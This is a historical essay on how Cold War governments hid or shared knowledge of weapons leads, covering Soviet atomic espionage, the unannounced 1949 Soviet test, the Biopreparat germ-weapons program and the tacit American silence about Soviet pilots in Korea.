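The censorship was meant to keep information from Germany, but it alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. In 1942, while serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, he came across recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short popular account, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to resume its research and build a bomb.

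Flyorov could draw this conclusion because physicists had published on fission for more than a year before they stopped. The journals revealed none of the censored results, but an expert could infer from the gap that someone thought them worth hiding. Breit's committee could have reduced this risk only by letting more harmless papers through or planting false ones.

Flyorov's letter probably did not start the Soviet program by itself. It was at most one of several warnings, and the others contained far more detail. In October 1941 a spy in London had sent Moscow the Maud Report, in which a committee of British physicists concluded that a bomb was feasible. A New York Review of Books review of historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* says that this report and intelligence about a German project made Stalin think seriously about resuming nuclear research. Officials consulted several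 scientists without telling them about the intelligence. The Wilson Center, which publishes translated Soviet documents, credits both the scientists and the spies.

### What the spies set off and what Hiroshima set off

The American program, the Manhattan Project, began in earnest in 1942 under General Leslie Groves. The official history mentioned earlier records that the program's leaders hoped, among other things, to make Germany less likely to speed up its own work. The priority seems to have been different for the Soviet Union, which Groves tried to deprive of materials as well as knowledge. The historian Michael Gordin said in a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010) that Groves gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium deposits. Groves also ordered the bombing of a plant north of Berlin that had made uranium metal for the German project.

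These measures suggest that he wanted to delay a Soviet bomb, whether or not the Soviets knew about the American one. They also revealed American intentions to the Soviets. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway said that Soviet intelligence knew of the bombing and understood that the Americans were trying to keep uranium out of Soviet hands.

The secret of the bomb itself had leaked long before. Holloway's account makes it possible to set what Moscow learned beside what it did.

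| When | What Moscow learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | The Maud Report found a bomb feasible within two or three years | Nothing |
| By September 1942 | More intelligence arrived, including some on German work | Stalin ordered a small research project |
| From late 1944 | A spy at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, described the plutonium bomb | Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, took over the project and in May 1945 supported a request for about 400 more staff at its main laboratory |
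| July 1945 | Agents reported that a test was due, and Truman mentioned a new weapon to Stalin | Stalin spoke of speeding up, according to later memoirs |
| August 1945 | An American bomb destroyed Hiroshima | Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority |

Four years of espionage had led to a Soviet project that employed perhaps a thousand people. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that set up a special committee under Beria and a directorate to build and run the plants. He later told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them finding and mining uranium. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* also places the project's shift from research to a high-priority industrial effort after Hiroshima.

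The war explains part of the delay. When the Maud Report arrived, the German army was advancing on Moscow, and a weapon that would take three years to build was of little use. But Beria and Kurchatov made their modest request for more staff in May 1945, the month Germany surrendered, so the end of the war in Europe did not by itself produce a crash program.

Soviet leaders also had trouble believing their spies. Beria thought the information from London was too good and might be a trap. Kurchatov, who read the Maud Report in late 1942, judged that excellent physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought. But he still lacked the industrial support he needed, and in September 1944 he was pleading with Beria for more. Politicians learned from Hiroshima that the bomb worked and was more destructive than they had expected, and they could not dismiss the evidence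 as disinformation.

Spies helped the Soviet Union build the bomb once it had decided to. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, each reported that plutonium had to be compressed by an implosion because it would not work in the simplest type of bomb, which fires one piece of material into another. According to the historian William Burr (2009), intelligence saved the Soviet project a year or two. Much of the Soviets' other information came from the Smyth Report, an official technical history that the United States published six days after Hiroshima. Gordin said that Groves allowed it to include only what a good laboratory could work out within one or two years. Soviet officials translated the report and distributed it widely, but Beria let only a few senior scientists see the stolen papers.

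After the war the United States tried to hide the size of its arsenal, which could make its lead look larger than it was, because it had very few bombs. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives the numbers as nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and 56 in 1948, far too few to seriously threaten a country the size of the Soviet Union. Fuchs had also told the Soviets that the arsenal was small. This may help explain why Stalin, while racing to build a bomb, refused to make diplomatic concessions to the only country that had one.

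### Truman's remark at Potsdam

In July 1945 President Truman met Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam. The United States had tested its first bomb on 16 July and planned to use others against Japan within weeks. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, had warned that failing to tell Stalin beforehand would damage the allies' relations with him. Gordin's *How Much Did Stalin Know?* quotes a committee of senior officials and scientists that had unanimously seen "considerable advantage" in telling the Russians. Churchill was reluctant to tell Stalin until the test succeeded, and then thought the news might help in negotiations.

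On 24 July Truman walked over to Stalin during a break, deliberately leaving his own interpreter behind. He mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force but did not call it atomic. The interpreter, Charles Bohlen, later explained that Truman did not want to suggest the development was "particularly momentous".

Witnesses disagree about Stalin's reply. Truman remembered him saying that he hoped the Americans would use the weapon against Japan, Britain's foreign secretary heard only a "thank you", and Stalin's interpreter recalled a nod. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, concluded that Stalin had not grasped the importance of the news. Truman insisted in 1959 that Stalin had known "no more about it than the man in the moon". But Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb around 10 July, and Stalin probably saw the report before the conference.

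According to the American sources that Gordin quotes, Truman made the remark to preserve trust among allies and gain an advantage in bargaining. The sources don't mention a fear that Stalin would speed up his own project, and Truman did not think Stalin had one. Holloway adds another concern, that Stalin would ask for details if he were told more. So although the remark might have kept an ignorant rival calm, Truman probably did not intend that.

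Stalin already knew about the bomb, and in Gordin's view he distrusted Truman more because Truman would not say "atomic" in his presence. Three members of the Soviet delegation wrote in their memoirs that Stalin then spoke of speeding up the bomb project. Gordin infers that Truman appears to have accelerated the Soviet program. The evidence is thin, because the memoirs were written much later and the decree followed Hiroshima, which would have been reason enough to issue it.

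Holloway thinks a frank statement to Stalin might have done less harm to relations, but that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway and might have taken the news as a threat. When Holloway began his book, he agreed with Bohr, who hoped that openness could lead to international cooperation, but he no longer did by the time he finished it.

### The test that Moscow did not announce

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce the test. This time the country that was behind hid its progress. It makes sense for a country in that position to do so if the leader would respond by working harder, as the leading firm does in Kocourek's model of a patent race when its rival draws level.

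Before the test, Soviet secrecy had worked very well. The United States had no spies in the country and did not know when the project had begun, how much uranium it had or how much American material it had stolen. Groves eventually estimated that the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb. He based this partly on his control of uranium, but that was classified, so he couldn't use it to persuade anyone without clearance. Physicists who knew their Soviet colleagues tended to guess about five years. In 1948 and 1949 the CIA judged mid-1953 the most probable date, with mid-1950 just possible. It repeated the 1953 estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test. The Soviets were behind their own schedule, as Kurchatov had first aimed for 1947.

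Burr, citing Holloway's book, writes that Stalin and his colleagues kept the test quiet to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their own weapons work. But Burr quotes no Soviet document giving this motive, so it is best treated as the historians' inference.

It is reasonable to infer that the Soviet Union hid its first test to avoid provoking an American build-up. It had exploded its only bomb, and at the end of 1951 it still had only a handful it could deliver, so an early build-up would have caught it nearly defenceless. But Stalin may also have wanted to conceal that he had no bomb left to deter an attack. The secrecy may have been partly habit, since the Soviet state hid almost everything about its weapons, including, until the 1980s, the name of the physicist who ran its bomb laboratory.

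The Soviet test stayed secret for only a few days. The United States had begun setting up a system to detect foreign nuclear tests in 1947, and an interim version was operating routinely by the spring of 1949. On 3 September an American weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska with filters that collected dust from the air, and technicians found radioactive traces on them. The system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes. More flights followed, British aircraft collected samples north of Scotland, and the US Navy examined rainwater. The analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August.

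Truman announced the first Soviet nuclear test on 23 September 1949. History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019) attributes his timing to a wish to forestall a triumphant announcement from Moscow. If so, the White House misread the Soviet government, which probably did not intend to make one. Truman said in his restrained *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949) that everyone had expected other nations to develop atomic energy eventually. He gave neither the date of the explosion nor any hint of how the Americans had detected it. The Soviet leaders had not known that the detection system existed, and learned how it worked from spies at the British Embassy in Washington.

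TASS, the Soviet news agency, replied two days later. According to a newspaper report of the time, Papers Past's *Russia and the Atomic Bomb*, TASS claimed that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of the bomb since 1947 and that this gave "not the slightest ground for alarm". It did not admit to a test. In 1947 the Soviet Union had an experimental reactor but no bomb. The same report quoted Berlin sources as saying that a Soviet official in Germany had dated the decisive stage of the work to January 1949.

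Moscow may have had two purposes in giving a false date. The date made the explosion old news, which gave the Americans less reason to react, and it hinted that the Soviet Union had already had two years to stockpile bombs. Soviet newspapers played the statement down, which fits the first purpose. Papers Past's *Grave Doubts Held* reports that some people in Moscow expected the statement to make American militarists think twice, which fits the second.

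### The hydrogen bomb

According to American Heritage, the American public took the news of the Soviet bomb calmly and worried more about its timing than about the bomb itself. The timing meant that either the Soviets were much cleverer than Americans had thought or they had spies in American laboratories.

Within the government, the Soviet test changed the outcome of an argument over the hydrogen bomb, which could be far more powerful than existing atomic bombs. American scientists had discussed it since 1942. In October 1949 most of those consulted opposed a crash program, and the main committee of scientific advisers objected on moral grounds. The physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had long wanted to build the bomb, and argued that the United States now had to answer the Soviet advance with a larger one. Truman agreed, and announced the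 program at the end of January 1950. In April a policy paper, NSC 68, called for a huge increase in military spending.

Burr notes that the Soviets had hoped to avoid this. If he is right about their motive, their fear was well founded. But the demand for a hydrogen bomb predated the test. In Gordin's account, the test gave a powerful new argument to people who already wanted to escalate.

It's harder to say whether Soviet secrecy made the American reaction stronger. If the Americans had followed Soviet progress year by year, the test might have shocked them less, but they might also have started on the hydrogen bomb sooner. The United States went four years without a crash program while its analysts expected the Soviet bomb much later, so the secrecy may have gained the Soviet Union some time, even though the final surprise worked against it.

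The Soviet Union reacted to the American announcement much as it had to Hiroshima. Its spies had reported early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and in 1948 its leaders set up two groups to study possible designs. In the summer of 1949 a meeting of physicists recommended going ahead. According to Holloway, Beria did nothing because he was preoccupied with the coming atomic test. Nearly six months passed after that test without a decision. Once Truman's announcement appeared in the newspapers, Beria asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February 1950. Beria argued in his covering letter that the weapon would be difficult and expensive but that the enemy was going to have it.

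Later American tests offer a rare comparison. In November 1952 the United States exploded a hydrogen device with a yield of ten megatons. Holloway cites a newly released memo showing that Soviet officials weren't even sure it had been a hydrogen explosion, although many people had assumed that it spurred the Soviet program. The officials did not know its power and paid it limited attention. By the next big American tests, in the spring of 1954, Soviet aircraft were collecting fallout, and the Soviets could tell that these were hydrogen explosions. Holloway thinks this prompted their physicists to find the more powerful two-stage design that they tested in November 1955. But Soviet researchers also knew far more by 1954, having tested a simpler hydrogen weapon the year before, so they may already have been close to the new design.

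## Biopreparat, the hidden Soviet germ-weapons program

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and by the end of 1972 it had destroyed its stocks. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union initially opposed the idea but accepted it in 1971. In April 1972 all three countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The treaty has no provision for inspections because American and Soviet negotiators removed that part of the British draft. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own program at the end of 1971, a few months before signing.

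Once the Americans had stopped, any Soviet program was a lead. Revealing it could not have discouraged the Americans, since they had already stopped, but it might have prompted them to restart. Theft was probably a minor worry because Western biologists were ahead in the techniques the Soviets wanted to use. This would be a nearly pure example of secrecy to avoid alarming a rival, except that the treaty gave Moscow a reason to hide the program however the Americans might react.

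### How the program began

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that some former weapons scientists attribute the program's growth in the 1950s mainly to an American scientist's postwar publications. By the late 1960s the program had stalled, and the military command considered closing it. Most senior defence officials thought nuclear weapons were far more useful, and Soviet biology had not recovered from the decades in which Stalin and Khrushchev suppressed genetics.

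Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov rescued the Soviet germ-weapons program. Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and politically ambitious biochemist, wrote to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging that the military adopt the new genetic techniques. He reportedly modeled his letter on a physicist's earlier appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. Smirnov, who had run the existing program since the 1950s, supported him within the armed forces.

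Several scientists who knew Ovchinnikov said he had no personal interest in weapons. He wanted money for molecular biology, and feared that the gap between Soviet and Western science would become impossible to close. He is said, perhaps apocryphally, to have remarked that the Central Committee would ignore an offer of ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

The American lead that worried Soviet biologists was real, public and mostly civilian. One of Ovchinnikov's colleagues recalled being struck that Congress had given geneticists $10 million in the 1971 budget. Soviet scientists who knew they were behind presented this lead as a military threat because the military had the money to fund their work.

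### Size and cover

A secret 1971 decree ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that would run most of the new research. It reported to a directorate of the General Staff, the military's central planning body. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements, so a new group of biological institutes did not look out of place. In 1974 the government issued a separate decree promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave the scientists the civilian research they had wanted.

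Estimates of the program's size vary partly because writers count different things. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 research, development and production sites across several ministries, plus a large test range. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. The fullest history of the program is Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 book. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of it, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, gives a total of 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. Common estimates for Biopreparat alone range from 30,000 to 40,000 people.

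Biopreparat hid its purpose from most of these people as well as from foreigners. CISSM (2013), a set of slides by Leitenberg for a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, describes cover stories that Soviet officials called legends. The "open legend", told to neighbours and other outsiders, was that an institute did civilian work. About 15% of its work really was civilian, to make the story believable. The "closed legend" was that the institute studied how to defend the country against biological attack. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the purpose was to make weapons. At one institute, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance.

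Many of the others probably guessed. Igor Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, said that only someone very naive could have failed to see what the work was for. But an employee who guessed had no documents and could not safely discuss it. In every institute, two departments of the KGB, the Soviet security service, kept the records and controlled all communications. The institutes used post-office box numbers as addresses, and Central Committee papers called the subject "Special Problems".

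The treaty was awkward for the officials running the program. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported in 1975 that the treaty had come into force but did not print the articles stating what it banned. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about it. Staff at the military institutes did learn of it, but were also told that the Americans were breaking it.

### Why Moscow hid the program

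No available document from 1971 explains the secrecy. Zilinskas writes that all the papers from that period on the offensive program remain classified, so historians must rely on interviews, memoirs and some later Kremlin files.

Those files suggest that the Soviet Union hid the program because of the treaty. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes translations of several of them. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information on biological weapons with the United States. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all the Soviet Union's earlier claims that it had never had such weapons. He feared that the Soviet Union would be caught lying. However, he was writing nearly 20 years after the program expanded, when there was already a long record of lies to protect.

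A public scandal over germ weapons in 1971 could also have deprived the Soviet Union of Western trade, even if no American laboratory had reopened in response. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, was improving relations with the West, and Zilinskas quotes him as telling colleagues that year, "We need their credits, their agriculture, and their technology." In the same remarks, he promised to continue massive military programs.

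Secrecy also prevented countermeasures. Zilinskas thinks the General Staff liked the idea of weapons that no adversary knew about and so could not defend against. He lists the good chance of keeping the program secret among six factors behind the decision to expand it. He also notes that a hidden weapon can't deter anyone. The Soviet Union accepted this drawback for 20 years, which suggests that its planners valued surprise more than deterrence, or thought that nuclear weapons already provided enough deterrence.

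The evidence that Soviet officials feared an American revival is much weaker. Leitenberg's slides for CISSM describe the end of the American program as an opportunity for the Soviet Union to gain a one-sided advantage. Officials who saw it this way would have wanted the Americans to stay out, and so would have had good reason not to alarm them. But neither Leitenberg nor Zilinskas cites a Soviet official who said so. The motive also makes sense only if those officials believed that the Americans had stopped.

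### The American program that did not exist

Every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings at which officers said the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. The officers never presented evidence, and some of the scientists saw the briefings as a crude appeal to patriotism.

Soviet officials could also have checked. Reporters watched the United States destroy its weapons, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation to a former weapons centre that was becoming a cancer laboratory, though he complained that the visit was superficial. Moscow's explanation was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. Inspecting a closed laboratory could not disprove that, and the Soviet Union was about to hide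 its own weapons program in civilian institutes.

American writing on the subject may have added to the suspicion. In 1970 a US Army journal printed a speculative article on future biological weapons. In the Soviet Union, a military journal would almost always have needed official approval for such a piece, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably assumed the American article had been approved too.

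The leaders' beliefs are harder to establish. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from their own reports that the American program had ended, but may not have passed this on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for new weapons. In 1990 Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, was still telling the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that the United States had a program too. Soviet intelligence never identified a possible site for such work.

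The United States had encouraged this belief. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans. At first they aimed to mislead Soviet scientists about which weapons the United States was pursuing. After Nixon's announcement, the Americans also claimed through the operation that an offensive program was continuing in secret.

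Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish". The National Security Council and the CIA learned of it only in 1971, when someone at an FBI briefing realised what it meant and reported it. The messages had stopped by the middle of that year. It's not clear whether the Americans just stopped sending them or sent a last one to explain the change.

Historians disagree about how much harm the deception did. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history suggested that the false stories might have led to a large expansion of one part of the Soviet program, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the operation had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. None of the people he interviewed had heard of it,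 and he found no mention of it in the Central Committee papers he had seen.

Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, however, so they are poor evidence about a decision made in 1971. The deception could have had some influence, because it ended a few months before the Soviet leadership approved the expansion. But Ovchinnikov had his own reasons to promote the program, and the intelligence services would probably have exaggerated the American threat anyway. The false reports most likely made a convenient belief harder to challenge, and perhaps increased the production of particular weapons.

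The United States did more to reassure the Soviet Union than a government normally does when it gives up a weapon, and the Soviet program still grew. A rival that expects to be deceived may accelerate in response to a lead it has imagined, which limits what hiding a lead can achieve. A rival's acceleration is therefore not proof that a secret has leaked.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals with a military biological institute. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies concluded that the institute had accidentally released spores into the air, which would have been strong evidence of a banned program.

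The dispute lasted more than a decade. The Carter and Reagan administrations made six or seven formal protests, and the Soviet Foreign Ministry accused them of harming the treaty and destroying good relations. Between 1986 and 1988 a Soviet medical official presented the meat story to audiences in Geneva and the United States. *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988), a declassified memorandum to the CIA's deputy director, reports a public meeting on the subject at the National Academy of Sciences and plans for more at Johns Hopkins and Harvard.

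Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. According to Dawn, he acknowledged in 1992, as president of Russia, that the anthrax had come from the military compound. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), a study in *Science*, provided independent evidence. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the institute to the edge of the city, and livestock had died further along the same line. Bad meat would not have produced this pattern, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak.

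The outbreak revealed one facility but not the extent of the program. American intelligence understood very little about Soviet biological weapons in the 1970s, though Leitenberg thinks its assessments improved a good deal after the early 1980s. Even so, Davis (2014), who worked on biological threats for British defence intelligence, describes in *The Elephant in the Room* a "Nuclear Blindness" among Western officials that lasted until 1989. He says almost nobody in government could imagine a serious danger other than nuclear weapons. This lack of interest, along with the Soviets' own precautions, helped keep the program secret.

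### The defectors and the private protests

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Davis helped debrief him, and the British shared what they learned with the United States. The existence of a Soviet program had been in doubt for ten years, and its scale had stayed secret for almost 18.

Kremlin papers show that the Politburo was already discussing the program by November 1986, because negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty were likely to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites, and they might expose the program. The Politburo planned to destroy the stockpiles and continue the research. The military repeatedly won extra time, and Leitenberg thinks that destruction started only in late 1989. The prospect of inspections seems to have alarmed Moscow more than seven years of American accusations over Sverdlovsk.

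On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest, saying that they knew of a large secret program. The next day Zaikov sent Gorbachev a partly false account. The American secretary of state, James Baker, raised the matter with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, on a sightseeing drive outside Moscow, with only two interpreters in the car. President Bush raised it with Gorbachev at Camp David in June. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen approaches by senior American and British officials between May 1990 and July 1991. Shevardnadze, who later wrote in his memoirs that "lying is always unproductive", denied that the program existed, as did Gorbachev.

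Washington and London did all this in private. Leitenberg's slides summarise their message as a wish to settle the matter quietly, without public discussion. Gorbachev was agreeing to large cuts in nuclear and conventional weapons and to the reunification of Germany. Food shortages and independence movements were already weakening him at home, and the two governments did not want to weaken him further. For about two years, they were in effect helping to keep a rival's secret.

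After private pressure, American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived. The pressure did not end the program, and Gorbachev may not have been able to end it even if he had tried, since the military was misleading him and the KGB controlled what he heard. The secrecy that hid the program from foreigners also made it very hard for the Soviet government to control.

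The United States pressed harder once Yeltsin took over, and forced him to admit publicly in early 1992 that there had been an offensive program. He ordered it closed in April. He had promised to dismiss the officials who had run it, but he left them in their posts. That autumn Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States, where he became known as Ken Alibek. He had been much more senior than Pasechnik, and he confirmed and added to Pasechnik's account.

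### What the West did with the knowledge

In September 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open its military biological sites to visits. The agreement was reciprocal, an idea Soviet negotiators had persuaded the State Department to accept in 1990. Davis thinks reciprocity was a serious mistake. The Russians asked to see American facilities they knew the Americans would refuse to open, then claimed that the Americans were the ones hiding something. The talks ended in 1996 without visits to the main military laboratories. Vladimir Putin's government has since withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and says the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

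The West had more success with the civilian institutes. The United States and the European Union paid many of their scientists to do peaceful research, which gave foreigners access to the sites and helped keep the scientists from selling their skills elsewhere. But GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the US government's auditors, warned that the money could sustain Russia's weapons institutes or pay for offensive work.

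Neither Leitenberg nor Zilinskas reports that the United States restarted its offensive program, and Davis told Congress in 2014 that neither the United States nor Britain had biological weapons. Russian officials have continued to allege otherwise. If anyone in Moscow feared that exposure would provoke the United States to restart its program, that fear was not borne out.

This is weak evidence about what would have happened if the secret had come out earlier. By 1990 the Soviet Union was falling apart, and Western governments had more to gain from helping it disarm than from matching its weapons. In 1975 they would have faced a strong adversary that had just broken a new treaty. But the United States had given up biological weapons partly because its government thought they had little military use, and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. So even in 1975, news of the Soviet program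 might have led it to spend more on vaccines and detectors without reopening its weapons plants.

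## Secrets kept by both sides: Soviet pilots in Korea and Israel's bomb

When American and British officials learned the size of the Soviet germ-weapons program, they protested in private and told the public nothing for about two years. Governments sometimes keep a rival's secret without even discussing it with the rival, because disclosure would hurt both sides. This is called tacit collusion.

The political scientist Austin Carson developed a theory of this behaviour in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), an article on the Korean War, and then in a book, *Secret Wars* (2018). Both works are about secret military interventions, but they also bear on technological leads. A government that uncovers a rival's lead has to decide whom to tell, and alarm among its own voters and legislators may make it speed up its own work.

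### Why a rival might keep the secret

Carson begins with a major power that secretly sends forces to help one side in a foreign war because it wants to avoid setting off a larger one. According to a Hudson Institute review of the book, a secret force may have to be smaller and is harder to supply, and its government gets no credit for standing by an ally. Other major powers also almost always detect the intervention despite the secrecy.

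A rival that detects a covert intervention has good reasons to expose it. In *Austin Carson* (2019), an E-International Relations interview, Carson notes that exposing an adversary can reveal its weaknesses and speed up countermeasures. But voters and politicians who learn that a hostile power is attacking their soldiers may demand retaliation, and their leaders may then have to escalate a war they wanted to contain. The intervening power may also take the accusation as a sign that the rival no longer cares about keeping the war limited.

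A rival that stays silent avoids both dangers. The intervening power notices the silence and can infer that the rival also wants to keep the war small, so the two can cooperate without negotiating. Carson borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to theatre. The two governments are like actors who can see backstage, while the public sees only the performance of a limited war.

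This arrangement can continue even after the press reports it. Carson calls an intervention an "open secret" when the press has widely exposed it but governments still refuse to acknowledge it. Leaders feel less pressure to respond to an attack that nobody has officially admitted.

### The air war over Korea

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Truman sent American forces, assuming that the Soviet Union would not send its own. *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement* (Lineer, 1993), a US Army thesis that draws on declassified files, traces what happened to that assumption. On 8 October, two American jets strafed a Soviet airfield about 60 miles beyond the Korean border, which Korean War Educator attributes to a navigational error. Moscow hardly reacted, and American intelligence took this as confirmation that it meant to stay out. A briefing paper of 12 October predicted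 that the Soviets would intervene only if they had decided to start a global war.

Less than three weeks later, on 1 November, swept-wing jets attacked United Nations aircraft over the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. The Washington Times (2003), reviewing a history of the air war, reports that the pilots were Russian. They flew MiG-15 fighters with North Korean markings from bases in China, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *A U.S. Navy vs. Soviets Overwater Dogfight, 18 November 1952*. Soviet crews then took part in every major air battle until the spring of 1953. Estimates of the total Soviet force, including anti-aircraft units, range from 40,000 to 70,000 people. In their records, the Soviets claimed to have destroyed 1,097 enemy aircraft.

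The Americans had solid evidence of this within five months. At the end of March 1951, their listening stations picked up urgent radio traffic "in excellent Russian" between fighters and ground controllers in Korea. In an intelligence digest, *Russian pilots identified in Korean War* (1951), the CIA called this the first acceptable evidence of Soviet pilots in combat and said it expected the Soviets to limit themselves to protecting Chinese and North Korean supply lines. Winter-Levy recounts in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (2019) that by late 1951 and early 1952, intelligence memos described a "de facto air war" between the United Nations and the Soviet Union. The CIA estimated that up to 30,000 Russians and more than 150 of their aircraft were involved.

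The US government told the public none of this. It accused Moscow of planning and directing the war but never of fighting in it, and President Eisenhower stayed silent too after he took office in 1953. That December, with the war over, the American delegate told the UN General Assembly that Soviet officers had run the North Korean prison camps, but he didn't mention the pilots. An official preparing for the debate had written that the Americans were holding back their evidence of Soviet troops "for rebuttal purposes". At least some officials therefore saw the secret as something they could use if the Soviets provoked them enough.

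The public learned the secret much later than the American government did. A short item in The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (6)* mentioned the Soviet pilots in 1981, citing an unnamed academic. The US Air Force's official history still suggested in 1983 that the pilots had been Chinese. In 1989, a Soviet military newspaper published an account of the Soviet pilots' part in the war.

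### Why Washington said nothing

Paul Nitze, a senior State Department official during the war, later explained that the American public would have demanded retaliation if it had known of the Soviet role. Carson's theory predicts this motive, although Nitze was speaking from memory. In Lineer's reconstruction of how officials might have reasoned, Truman could disclose the Soviet role, do nothing, or actively conceal it. Disclosure risked public pressure for a declaration of war, and if he did nothing, that pressure might still arise. The documents show that the State Department coordinated a policy of concealment, but they contain less evidence of its reasons.

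The silence may have had other causes. The Hudson Institute review argues that a government reveals its weakness if it complains about an intervention and then does little to counter it. This fits the American position, since officials thought they needed at least two years to rebuild their forces for a world war. The review adds that a government may worry about frightening a dovish public or nervous allies. In the spring of 1953 Eisenhower told his advisers that many Europeans dreaded global war more than surrender to communism, and that he did not want to lose them as allies. He was discussing a wider offensive, not disclosure, but news that Americans and Soviets were fighting each other could also have alarmed those allies.

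The Soviet government had its own reason for secrecy. Lineer points out that admitting the intervention in Korea would have spoiled its diplomacy and propaganda, which presented the country as neutral.

Governments keep quiet for fear that hawks would force them to do more if the news came out, or that doves would make them do less. Only the first fear is a reason to think that hiding a lead slows a race.

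In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, Goddard (2020) introduces three reviewers who largely accept Carson's theory but question its limits. John Schuessler reports that it correctly explains 12 of the 16 interventions in the book. He also sees a tension in it, because if a major war would be disastrous for everyone, it isn't obvious why hawks would have so much influence or why rivals would struggle so much to signal restraint. He suspects that secret wars happen where both powers care about the outcome but could tolerate losing. By that reasoning, the theory would not apply to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Carson answers that a series of smaller retaliations may lead leaders into a large war that none of them wants.

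Jessica Weeks doubts that elected leaders would so readily choose silence. Voters who don't know what their government is doing may think it weak, and if the secret leaks, they may feel that it has bypassed democratic checks. She also points out that in Carson's account, each country's silence depends partly on the silence of others, which leaves open why they all keep quiet in some cases. Carson accepts that looking weak is a real drawback. But he notes that both democracies and dictatorships have colluded, so the type of government can't explain the pattern.

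Dan Reiter thinks the military task often decides whether a state intervenes in secret. China could not have driven the Americans out of North Korea with a force small enough to hide, so it had to intervene openly. He also warns that governments that want secrecy often destroy the records, which makes all such cases hard to judge.

### The difference between hiding from a rival and hiding with one

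A secret kept from a rival fails once the rival's intelligence service discovers it. The Soviet Union didn't announce its 1949 atomic test, but the United States detected it and Truman made it public within three weeks. Two rivals can also keep a secret together, and that kind survives detection. Such tacit collusion can't begin until detection has happened, because neither side can reciprocate restraint it doesn't know about.

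When both governments keep a lead secret, voters, legislators and other countries don't know about it. This matters because they often control the money. As the discussion of patent races noted, a rival's scientists may know they are behind long before anyone gives them a larger budget. If both governments keep the lead out of public debate, those scientists may wait years for the money.

Three conditions have to hold for tacit collusion:

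- Both sides know the secret, and each has reason to think the other knows.
- Both fear how third parties or their own public would react.
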